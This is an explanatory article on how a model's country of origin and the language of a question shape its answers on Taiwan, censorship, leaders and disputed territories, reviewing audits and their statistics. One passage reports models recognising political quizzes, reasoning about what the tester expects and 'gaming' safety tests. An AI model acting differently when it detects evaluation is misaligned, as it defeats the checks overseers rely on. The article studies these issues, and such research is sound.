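# Developer nationality and the geopolitical leanings of frontier AI models

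## What a geopolitical leaning is and where it could arise

The geopolitical leaning of an AI model is a repeatable tendency to favour one state's position, conduct or wording over another's. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Companies in several countries build them, and the models differ in how they answer questions on which governments disagree.

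One such question is whether Taiwan is part of China. The government in Beijing claims the island as its territory. Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, has its own elected government, military and currency, but most states do not recognise it as a country. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, asked the chatbot app of the Chinese company DeepSeek a version of this question in Chinese and English. In Chinese, the app answered that Taiwan has always been an inseparable part of China. This is an endorsement, an answer that states a government's official position as fact or as right. In English, the app produced 662 words that described Taiwan as independent in practice but not widely recognised in law. Seconds later it replaced them with "Let's talk about something else." This is a refusal, an answer that declines the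 question or gives no content. DeepSeek has since released newer models, which may answer differently.

Omission is harder to spot. An answer could set out Beijing's legal case on Taiwan without mentioning that Taiwan elects its own president, and it would contain no false sentence. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, reports that a Chinese model asked about government censorship of the internet left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The model wrote instead that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". The paper also records answers that dispute the premise of the question and answers that invent facts. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned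 winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A reader who did not already know who Liu was could not tell from the answer that it was wrong.

A leaning can also show in word choice, even when the question has nothing to do with sovereignty. When Li asked in Chinese about Taiwan's geography, the app called the island's tallest mountain "the highest peak in Eastern China", and it answered a request for travel tips by repeating that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China.

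Some readers can see even a balanced answer as a leaning. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an American advocacy group, faulted Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and several other chatbots for not giving a straight answer on Taiwan. It praised Grok 4.2, whose answer treated Taiwan as a country and attributed any refusal to call it one to politics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also bases its test on the premise that Taiwan is a sovereign state. An official in Beijing would object to the same balanced answer for the opposite reason, so any neutrality score depends on what the scorer considers neutral.

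### What does not count as a leaning

The word "repeatable" matters in the definition because a language model can answer the same question differently on two tries. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any single sample drawn from it. A leaning is a property of the distribution, so one screenshot of an outrageous answer is very weak evidence of a leaning.

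Researchers define geopolitical leaning differently. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) looks for models that favour one country's account of a historical event over another's. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing firm Vals AI, uses a broader definition. It counts a response as leaning towards China if the response agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of values. The last criterion extends beyond geopolitics, since a model could favour strong government everywhere without taking a side between China and the United States.

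A leaning need not be a factual error. The Japan Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, scored chatbots in 2026 by how often their answers matched Beijing's official view on disputes with Japan. According to *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* (陳威睿, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the study's author stressed that the score does not show whether an answer is right or wrong. It also does not prove that China set out to influence the models. Models can also make errors that reflect no leaning. Pan and Xu point out that a falsehood like the one about Liu Xiaobo can come from filtering or from a model having had little text about him to learn from. If a model's errors consistently suit one government, the pattern is a leaning whatever its cause.

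Left-right bias is different from a geopolitical leaning. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, describe a 2023 controversy in which users found that ChatGPT wrote poems praising Joe Biden but refused to do the same for Donald Trump. A Democrat and a Republican who disagree about that may agree entirely about Taiwan, and a model that favours neither party can still describe the world from the US government's point of view.

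An influence campaign needs someone to run it. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, comes closest to linking leanings with influence campaigns. It distinguishes censorship, which withholds information, from what the Chinese Communist Party calls public opinion guidance, which curates the information people receive. It treats Chinese models as a new channel for that guidance abroad. The report may well be right about the ambition, but a leaning alone is not evidence of a plan, because a model can acquire one from its training text without anyone intending it.

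### How a model is made

The stages here follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts.

The developer first collects text, much of it from the internet. Staff and software then remove duplicates and harmful material and decide how much text to include from each source and language. National differences can enter at this stage because governments add text by running newspapers and remove it through censorship. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left some subjects, such as protests, largely absent from the Chinese text that developers train on. Companies abroad collect from the same web, so Chinese state media can reach American models too, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in the magazine *Fortune*. China's rules also oblige developers to ensure that their training data are lawful, and companies make their own choices about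 which sites to copy.

Next comes pretraining, the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in the collected text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make one quantity as small as possible on average over the whole collection:

−log p(actual next token | all the preceding text)

Training raises the probability the model gives to the words that come next in the text, so its probabilities move towards the frequencies in that text. Suppose that in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, "an inseparable part of China" followed "Taiwan is" nine times in ten, while in English the usual continuations were "an island" or "a democracy". A model that predicts well has to learn both patterns. They don't conflict, because its predictions depend partly on the language of the preceding text.

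This stage produces a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about Taiwan, it might continue in the style of a party newspaper or a blogger in Taipei, or it might write another quiz question.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then collects ratings of the model's own answers and adjusts its weights to favour answers like those that score well. Whoever writes the examples and the rating instructions decides what a good answer about Taiwan looks like. Companies make this choice, but in China the law constrains it. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and require providers to screen and retrain models to prevent illegal content. Training text from other countries can also enter at this stage through distillation, in which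 a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A model trained on a foreign model's outputs could pick up some of its leaning along with its skills.

Lin argues that a model is not neutral even before post-training, because the norms and gaps of its pretraining text are already in it. Lin also argues that post-training does more than mask the base model, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. How much each stage contributes is disputed. Bladon and Bent (2026) write that geopolitical bias is generally assumed to come from pretraining data, but they disagree, as their title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, suggests.

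Last, a company builds a product around the finished model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other parts to models such as GPT-5. Products can also include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that the software places ahead of the user's words. The operator may use it to tell the model to stay out of politics, or merely to mention that the model works for a firm in Shanghai. Many products also fetch web pages while composing an answer, which adds current text from sites that permit it. Separate programs called filters check the question or the reply and block what they are set to catch. Chinese law also applies at this stage, requiring developers to keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and register their services before a public launch, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. A filter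 seems to have removed the English answer that Li saw appear and vanish within seconds, since the model had already written the text.

A leaning could come from training text, national law or company choices, and these sources overlap a good deal. A law affects a model only through the company that carries it out, which may go further than the law requires. A state can shape the available text for decades before it passes any law on AI. A company may also adjust its model's answers to please customers when no regulator has asked it to. Pan and Xu treat such market aims, along with differences in data and technical resources, as alternatives to the censorship explanation.

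### The app and the download

Some developers keep their models' weights secret, while others publish them. Anyone can download, run and retrain a model with published weights, known as an open-weight model. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, points out that users can run such a model outside the developer's app and API (the interface through which other programs send questions to the company's servers).

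A downloaded model includes whatever training put into its weights, but not the filters on the company's servers or the company's system prompt. The new operator can replace the system prompt or leave it out. Lin examines DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. In the official app, server filters interrupted or overwrote replies on subjects such as Taiwan's political status. People who ran the weights on their own machines avoided those filters, but part of the censorship was in the weights and remained until somebody edited or retrained them.

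Two testers can therefore report contradictory results for "DeepSeek" without either making a mistake, if one uses the phone app and the other runs the downloaded weights. The API is a third case. Pan and Xu, who sent their questions through APIs, warn that this may not capture what ordinary users experience, because in manual checks they found censorship of whole conversations and accounts as well as single replies. With a closed model, outsiders cannot compare the app with the weights, because a refusal looks the same on screen whether it comes from the weights or from a filter.

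### The developer's country and the language of the question

The United States and China produce most of the leading models. Ozerov's list from October 2026 also includes models from France (Mistral), Canada (Command), Germany (Kolibri) and South Korea (Solar). The strongest models overall are American, but the best open-weight ones are Chinese. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Chinese laboratories release open weights partly because American export controls leave them short of advanced chips, and hosting firms elsewhere can supply the computing power once the weights are public. Many people will therefore use Chinese models on servers run by companies outside China.

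The developer effect is the difference between the answers that models from different countries give to the same question in the same language. The language effect is the difference between one model's answers to the same question in different languages. Lim and Röttger define both effects in nearly the same way and call the first the model origin effect.

The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester asks an American model and a Chinese model whether Taiwan is part of China, 100 times in each language, and counts the answers that endorse Beijing's position.

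| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 10 | 30 |
| Chinese model | 30 | 60 |

The developer effect is 20 points in English and 30 in Chinese. The language effect is 20 points for the American model and 30 for the Chinese one. A journalist who compares the American model in English with the Chinese model in Chinese will find a gap of 50 points and probably attribute all of it to nationality. But language accounts for 20 of those points if one changes the language first and 30 if one changes the model first, so there is no single correct split.

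This mistake is easy to make in everyday use, because people in China mostly ask Chinese models questions in Chinese. The two effects may also share a cause. If a Chinese developer trains on more mainland text, that text could also influence the model's English answers, and the apparent effect of nationality would be partly an effect of training data. Ozerov raises another possibility, that models infer who is asking from the language of the question and answer from that person's likely perspective. Asking the same question in Chinese would then be roughly like adding "I live in Beijing".

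Even a clean measurement of the developer effect does not identify its cause. Lim and Röttger can control the language of a prompt, but they cannot separate a model's origin from the make-up of its pretraining and post-training data, so they ask readers to treat all their findings about origin as descriptive. The labels "Chinese model" and "American model" each cover a combination of text, law and company decisions, and comparing finished models measures only their combined effect.

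## Putting the same questions to models from different countries

The direct way to measure a developer effect is an audit, which tests finished models from the outside. The tester collects questions, translates them, sends each one to every model in every language, and labels the answers. Another language model usually does the labelling, because a study can produce tens of thousands of answers. The tester needs no access to the training data or weights, so almost anyone can run an audit.

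Suppose a tester puts 100 questions about China to one American and one Chinese model in both English and Chinese. An answer scores +1 if it endorses Beijing's position, −1 if it criticises that position, and 0 if it is mixed. The averages in this table are invented.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American model | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Chinese model | 0.0 | +0.5 |

In English the Chinese model scores 0.6 higher than the American one, and in Chinese it scores 0.9 higher. The developer effect is the average of those differences, 0.75. Switching from English to Chinese raises the American model's score by 0.2 and the Chinese model's by 0.5, so the language effect is 0.35. The two effects add up to 1.1, the whole gap between the American model in English and the Chinese model in Chinese. Averaging is only a convention for dividing that gap, but it gives the same result whichever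 factor the tester changes first.

The language gap is also 0.3 wider in the Chinese model (0.5 against 0.2). This difference, called an interaction, is harder to estimate precisely than the developer and language effects. Scores between −1 and +1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so an average over 100 questions has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of up to 0.1. If the errors in the four cells are independent, the developer and language effects also have standard errors of up to 0.1, but the interaction has one of up to 0.2. An interaction of 0.3 could therefore be due to chance. Asking more questions would settle that, but one model per country would still not be a good sample of that country's models.

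The averages also depend on how the tester scores a refusal. For example, a model might criticise Beijing in 30 answers, endorse its position in 20 and refuse 50 times. It would score −0.1 if refusals count as 0, −0.2 if the tester leaves them out, and +0.4 if each refusal counts as +1, on the view that refusing to answer helps the censors. Ozerov's study for Vals AI uses the same scale, and readers can switch its charts between these three rules.

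A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to politics. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, handles this by varying both the sensitivity of the content and the model's origin. Suppose a Chinese model refuses 10% of harmless questions and 30% of sensitive ones, while an American model refuses 8% and 12%. Sensitive content then raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points in the Chinese model and 4 in the American one, leaving a 16-point difference to explain.

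### Twenty-five models on China

In October 2026 Ozerov compared ten Chinese models, eleven American ones and one each from South Korea, France, Canada and Germany. The models wrote free-form answers, in five languages, to hundreds of questions about China.

The chart of overall lean apparently runs from most to least pro-China, starting with DeepSeek R1 and ending with Grok 4.7. Chinese models take the first six places, and models from other countries take the last eleven. The places between are mixed. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 comes seventh, and MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, comes fourteenth, behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon and two other American models. Of the 150 possible pairs of a Chinese and a non-Chinese model, the Chinese model ranks as more pro-China in 142.

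Nationality predicts the order well, but Chinese models differ from one another. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and several governments. But GLM-5.3, from the same family, is in the top six. Some non-Chinese models also occasionally repeated Beijing's narratives.

Experts and journalists quickly noticed DeepSeek-R1's refusals when it came out, but Ozerov found that refusal is not the main way a pro-China lean appears. DeepSeek's latest model refuses many political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. The study of image models describes a similar shift from refusing to reframing, and China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) concludes that training has aligned Qwen3 models to give positive information on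 anything related to China. A tester who counts only refusals will miss much of this, and could rate a model that repeats official positions as less censored than one that refuses to answer.

Most of the models, including the American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models, as in the invented table. Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, produced slightly less favourable answers than Simplified.

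To test the explanation that models infer who is asking from the language of the question, Ozerov added a system prompt that placed the model inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. Mentioning the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean, and some models answered more favourably to China when the prompt mentioned mainland China. The questions stayed the same, so the stated setting must have caused these changes. Ozerov also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models form an internal estimate of a user's traits, such as gender and education, and that altering this estimate changes the answers. This makes the explanation plausible for language too, but a question in Chinese could also shift the answer more directly, by making phrases from Chinese-language text more likely.

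### Language against nationality

Ozerov's questions concern only China. Lim and Röttger also covered the United States, and they gave models writing tasks instead of asking for opinions. They sorted about 13,400 news articles into topics and picked 60 issues, 30 about each country, including American gun violence, the US plan to annex Greenland, Tibet and China's humanitarian aid. They inserted each issue into 100 templates for everyday writing tasks, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. Using three framings and two languages, they produced 36,000 prompts for each of four models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3. A language model labelled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

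Their results fit the same two-by-two layout. Each figure below is the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones, averaged over each country's two models.

| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Issues about China, American models | −25.0 | +1.4 |
| Issues about China, Chinese models | −16.2 | +25.7 |
| Issues about the US, American models | +7.4 | +13.5 |
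| Issues about the US, Chinese models | −5.7 | −14.9 |

On issues about China, the language effect is about 34 points and the developer effect about 17. Even the American models went from clearly critical in English to roughly balanced in Chinese. The Chinese models were also critical overall in English, only 9 points less than the American ones.

On issues about the United States, the developer effect is about 21 points. The language effect averages close to zero because prompts in Chinese made the American models about 6 points more favourable and the Chinese models about 9 points less favourable.

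These figures are rough, because "favourable" refers to the issue, not the country. Praise for Chinese-Russian cooperation against the United States counts as favourable on a US-related issue. The scores also depend on which issues were chosen. Lim and Röttger took the China-related issues from American news coverage and the US-related ones from Chinese coverage, so each list largely reflects how the other country's press covers the subject. The China list includes cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade. A list about railways and solar panels would probably have raised every score in the top half of the table.

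To compare the two effects without letting opposite shifts cancel, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. If P and Q are the proportions of the six labels in two conditions, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over the labels. The result is 0 when the proportions are identical and positive otherwise. The mean divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between countries of origin. The difference is statistically significant but not large, and on most issues the two effects were of similar size. Language tended to matter more on China-related issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, and origin on US-related ones. But origin also made a clear difference on the most sensitive Chinese subjects, including Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs.

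Audits differ on whether the choice of model or the language of the prompt has more effect on the output. *Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) used 11 models from five countries to generate about 74,000 passages in 16 languages. Prompt language explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in the models' neutral passages as the choice of model did. Pan and Xu studied refusals instead and found a larger gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models than between languages.

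I don't think these results conflict.

The two studies measure different things. A company that has to stop its model from discussing a forbidden subject will presumably do so in every language, whereas the tone of an answer may depend more on the text available in each language. Wang's 14 topics also include gender, immigration and climate change, which matter less to Chinese censors, and 16 languages leave more room for variation than two. Any share of variation depends on the mix of models, languages and topics tested.

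The usual direction of the language effect has exceptions. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes a test in which Qwen answered a question about foreign opinion of China and national security. The English answer followed the Chinese leadership's priorities more closely than the answers in Chinese and Danish did. Willison (2024) relayed an analysis of the older Qwen 2 that found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English. One question and one superseded model don't overturn the larger audits, but they are a reason to measure the language effect in each model.

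### Do models favour their own leaders?

*Do language models favor their home countries?*, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral rate six world leaders. The ratings ran from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) and covered the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The study distinguishes absolute bias, found by comparing ratings within one model, from relative bias, found by comparing different models' ratings of the same leader or country.

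In absolute terms, DeepSeek shows little favouritism towards China. It rated Xi Jinping level with or below other leaders on average, below neutral on human rights, and consistently below Emmanuel Macron. Among countries and international organisations, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. But DeepSeek leans towards Beijing relative to the three Western models, because it rated Xi and China significantly higher than they did. It also rated Vladimir Putin and Russia higher.

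Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did, so models do not always favour their home country's leader. It is hard to even ask whether American models do, because all four models rated Joe Biden positively and Donald Trump negatively. An owner's opinions did not reliably predict a model's ratings either. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, although Elon Musk, who runs the company behind it, had publicly taken a different view.

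GPT and DeepSeek also agreed more readily with false claims that glorified a leader when they rated that leader more highly. The link was weaker for false claims that attacked a leader, and DeepSeek censored such claims about both Xi and Macron. A favourable lean may therefore do more to spread flattering falsehoods than hostile ones.

### Questions, formats and judges

An audit that asks only about China can miss part of a Chinese model's leaning. CEIAS asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, with the topic rather than the country triggering the switch.

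The answer format also affects the results. When Ozerov made models reply in a structured yes-or-no form, some results changed substantially. The gap between Simplified and Traditional Chinese was slight in free answers but much larger in a multiple-choice test. Forced choices can mislead because they rule out mixed answers. They can also make a slight preference look like a firm position. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 and answer B a probability of 0.45, and the software always takes the more likely answer, the result is A every time.

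Forced choices also made the models much more likely to notice that they were being tested. Ozerov saw them reason about what response the tester expected. According to a research laboratory cited in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. A model that recognises a political quiz may answer it differently from an ordinary request, and the score alone doesn't show whether this makes the lean look larger or smaller. The everyday writing tasks that Lim and Röttger used have the advantage of looking less like a quiz.

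Lim and Röttger checked their LLM judge, the model that scores the answers, more carefully than most. People labelled 500 of the answers, half in English and half in Chinese, and the researchers tested six candidate judges on them. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a macro F1 score of 0.81. This score accounts for both missed labels and false alarms, is averaged over the six labels, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The judge did almost equally well in both languages, which is at least as important as the overall score. A judge that makes the same errors everywhere mostly blurs the differences, but one that mistook neutral texts for praise only in Chinese would produce a false language effect.

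For the main measurement, Wang trained a simple classifier for each combination of model, language and topic to tell the model's own favourable passages from its critical ones, then used it to locate the neutral passages between them. This keeps a judge's opinion out of the measurement, but because each model is compared only with itself, the method can't show whether a model's whole range of answers lies closer to one side.

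A model's answers can also depend on how it is accessed. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company finances as "high risk" when they went through its developer's own API, but answered the same questions through another company's proxy. Three DeepSeek models refused five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* reports that two early Chinese systems, Qianwen and Baichuan, answered differently on Chinese platforms than on the international site Hugging Face, and sometimes changed their stance when asked again in the same language.

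### Tests by companies with something to sell

Several recent audits come from companies that profit from doubts about Chinese models. The German firm Aleph Alpha published one in September 2026, using 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Xinjiang and internet censorship. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17 to 41% of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time and Mistral Small 92%.

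Aleph Alpha competes with the Chinese developers and sells AI to governments and companies that want to control their own systems. This commercial interest doesn't make its figures wrong, and the firm published its method and sample answers. But the percentages apply to questions chosen for their sensitivity. On general questions unrelated to China, the Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers, with some lapses. For example, when asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's management of the internet.

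Mistral's high score seems to conflict with Ozerov's ranking, in which Mistral Large 4 is closer to the Chinese models than any Claude or GPT model is. The two tests used different versions of Mistral, but both results could be right even for the same version. If Mistral gives mixed answers where Claude gives critical ones, Aleph Alpha would count the mixed answers as balanced, while Ozerov would score them 0 instead of −1, which puts Mistral closer to Beijing's position. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs* uses Mistral as its "unbiased" control, so its bias scores measure how far each model is from a French company's model.

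Qwen has attracted particular attention because so many companies build on it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported over 3 billion downloads and named Airbnb and Uber as users. The research behind the report found that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS also wrote that the model has "no memory of Tiananmen Square", which is probably too strong. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models frequently state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so the information is still in the weights. Testing a model's answers can therefore greatly understate what it has learned.

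Two more companies tested Qwen models in October 2026, and both distribute modified versions with less censorship. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, gives their results. Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and a language model, which Interpretic did not identify, judged 98 of 113 sensitive answers censored, or 87%. Hirundo asked a Qwen model for programmers its own 500 questions and found censorship, bias or propaganda in 47% of the answers. These figures don't show that the programmers' model is less censored, because the questions and scoring also differed. By 1 November no outside group had replicated either test. Governments also have a stake in such results, and the United States has run its own tests of Chinese models.

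Aleph Alpha found that an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, followed the Chinese party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha links this to Nvidia's post-training data, in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had written about 3,500 of 9.3 million examples (less than 0.04%). Such a small share could still matter if those examples were among the few that touched on Chinese politics, but the party line could equally have come from pretraining text. Asking the finished model more questions won't settle this; someone would have to retrain it without those examples and compare the answers.

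## What models say about disputed territory

Territorial disputes suit an audit because the possible answers are a short list of countries. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced the first large test of this kind, the BorderLines dataset. It covers 251 disputed territories from a May 2023 Wikipedia list, ranging from uninhabited rocks to Jammu and Kashmir. Each territory has a multiple-choice question, such as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?", written in English and in the main language of each claimant country, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages. The dataset also records each territory's controller, the country with official authority over it. Exactly one country controls each of 161 territories, and the dataset lists the controller of the other 90 as unknown.

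### The Spratly Islands in six languages

All the BorderLines scores start from one comparison: two answers score 100 if they name the same country and 0 if they don't. Factual recall compares the model's English answer with the controller. Consistency compares the model's answers in different languages with each other, pair by pair. Li and colleagues also measure what they call geopolitical bias, a narrower idea than a geopolitical leaning:

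(C − N) / N

Here C is how often the model names the controller when asked in the controller's language, and N is how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. A result of 0 means the language makes no difference.

China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei all claim the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea. In a follow-up study, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o who owns the islands, using the claimants' languages and English as a control. It answered "Vietnam" in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and "People's Republic of China" in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

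Six answers make 15 pairs. The four answers for Vietnam form 6 matching pairs and the two for China form 1, so consistency is 7/15, or about 47%. The other two scores can't be calculated for the Spratlys because they require a single controlling state, and several states occupy different islands.

The answers do not seem to favor the claimant whose language the question was asked in. The question in Tagalog did not produce "Philippines", the one in Malay did not produce "Malaysia" or "Brunei", and the one in the script used in Taiwan produced Beijing.

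Over the whole dataset, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in the other languages, a relative bias of about 22%. Its consistency score was 70.8. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper cut the bias to about 10%, and telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to about 34%.

These models are old. GPT-4o is several generations behind OpenAI's current ones, so the figure of 47 can't be assumed to hold for today's chatbots. Neither study tested a model from a Chinese developer, so BorderLines measures a language effect but not a developer effect.

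The follow-up is still useful because it tested fetching documents before answering, which chatbots now do routinely. Li, Luo and colleagues gave each model ten Wikipedia passages with every question. Passages in the language of the question had mixed effects. The consistency of Command-R, a Canadian model, rose from 64.2 to 74.3, while GPT-4o's fell from 79.9 to 77.2. Adding passages in English and the other claimants' languages worked better. Command-R's consistency reached 78.7, and its geopolitical bias fell from 28.7% to 5.9%. When the researchers supplied passages only in a language other than the question's, the bias reversed direction.

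But a model can give different answers based on the same text. In one test GPT-4o had to cite its sources, and the search returned the same neutral English document about the Spratlys whatever the language of the question. When asked in Vietnamese, GPT-4o wrote that the documents showed Vietnam's claims to be "well-established". When asked in Simplified Chinese, it chose China and pointed to the islands' administration under China's Hainan province.

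### Control, claim and title

"Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" can be read as a question about control, claims or legal title. Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, both countries claim it, and most states hold that it legally belongs to Ukraine. A person can therefore answer "Russia" about control and "Ukraine" about legal title without contradiction.

In BorderLines, GPT-4 chose Russia when asked in Russian which country Crimea belongs to, and added that the international community does not recognise the annexation. Asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and added that Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014. The two replies contain almost the same facts, but because GPT-4 had to choose one country, they count as a complete disagreement, with a consistency score of 0.

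The BorderLines answer key also reflects a choice, because it counts the country that controls a territory as the correct answer. A model that always names that country gets full marks. GPT-4 named Israel as the owner of the Golan Heights in both Hebrew and Arabic, which BorderLines counts as unbiased, although most states regard the area as Syrian land under Israeli control. Under the peacekeeper instruction, which told GPT-4 to follow a territory's internationally recognised status, it answered "Ukraine" for Crimea in both languages. That is a sensible answer about legal title, but BorderLines scores it against a key based on control.

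Other tests use different answer keys. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from how many facts they know, took its answers from the database Wikidata, which lists a cape in Crimea under Ukraine and Loaita Cay, one of the Spratlys, under Vietnam. The researchers noticed the problem and dropped the cay. But a model that consistently answered "Russia" for places in Crimea would get credit for knowledge on one test and not on the other.

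According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories*, the map's volunteers place the Senkaku Islands in Japan and the Paracel Islands in China because those states control them. They record claims separately, such as Vietnam's claim to the Paracels. An audit could likewise ask separate questions about who controls a territory, who claims it and who has legal title to it. A model that answered the first two correctly would then show its leaning only on the third.

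Unless claims to a territory are distinguished from legal title to it, a change in a model's wording can look like a change in its position. In *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023), ChatGPT answered one question about Crimea by calling its sovereignty "a matter of international dispute" and another by saying that international law gives sovereignty to Ukraine. The first answer is about claims and the second is about title, and both are defensible.

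### Ten questions about Taiwan

The developer's nationality shows most clearly in what models say about Taiwan. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ju-Chun Ko asked 17 models ten questions in English and Traditional Chinese in February 2026. The questions mix the three kinds. "Who governs Taiwan?" is about control, while "Which country does Taiwan belong to?" could be about control or title.

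Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the answer key treats one position as correct. To pass, an answer must acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), must not dodge the question, and must avoid a list of phrases that Ko associates with Beijing, including "province of China" and "One China principle". An answer fails if it contains some of these phrases in any context, so one that explained Beijing's position in order to reject it could fail. This is a real risk on the question about relations between Taiwan and China, which is hard to answer without mentioning the One China principle.

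Averaging Ko's results by the developer's country gives the following number of passes out of ten.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ten American models | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Six Chinese models | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The American and Chinese groups' average scores differ by more than six questions out of ten. Switching between English and Chinese changes each group's average by less than one question, in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none in either. Some of Qwen3 Max's failures were server error messages, so a filter probably blocked those questions before they reached the model. The remaining model, Mistral Large 3 from France, passed three questions in English and four in Chinese, closer to the Chinese group than the American one.

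A stricter or looser scoring key would change all of these numbers, but I doubt it would close a gap this large, because the output of several Chinese models included the explicit claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

Ko's claims about language are much weaker. The paper reports that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but its results show a difference in only 12. Fifteen is the number of models that missed a perfect score, and it includes consistent ones such as Llama 3.3, which passed the same nine questions in both languages.

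Ko also argues that Chinese models do worse in English than in Chinese, and suggests that their developers may have tuned them to spread propaganda abroad, though Ko calls this idea speculative. The main evidence is DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. All four questions that changed result went from a pass in Chinese to a fail in English. Ko calculates a probability of 0.046 that a gap this large would arise by chance, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test used is an approximation that works badly with four cases. If each question were equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. Among the other Chinese models, two passed one more question in Chinese than in English, one passed one more in English, and two passed none in either language.

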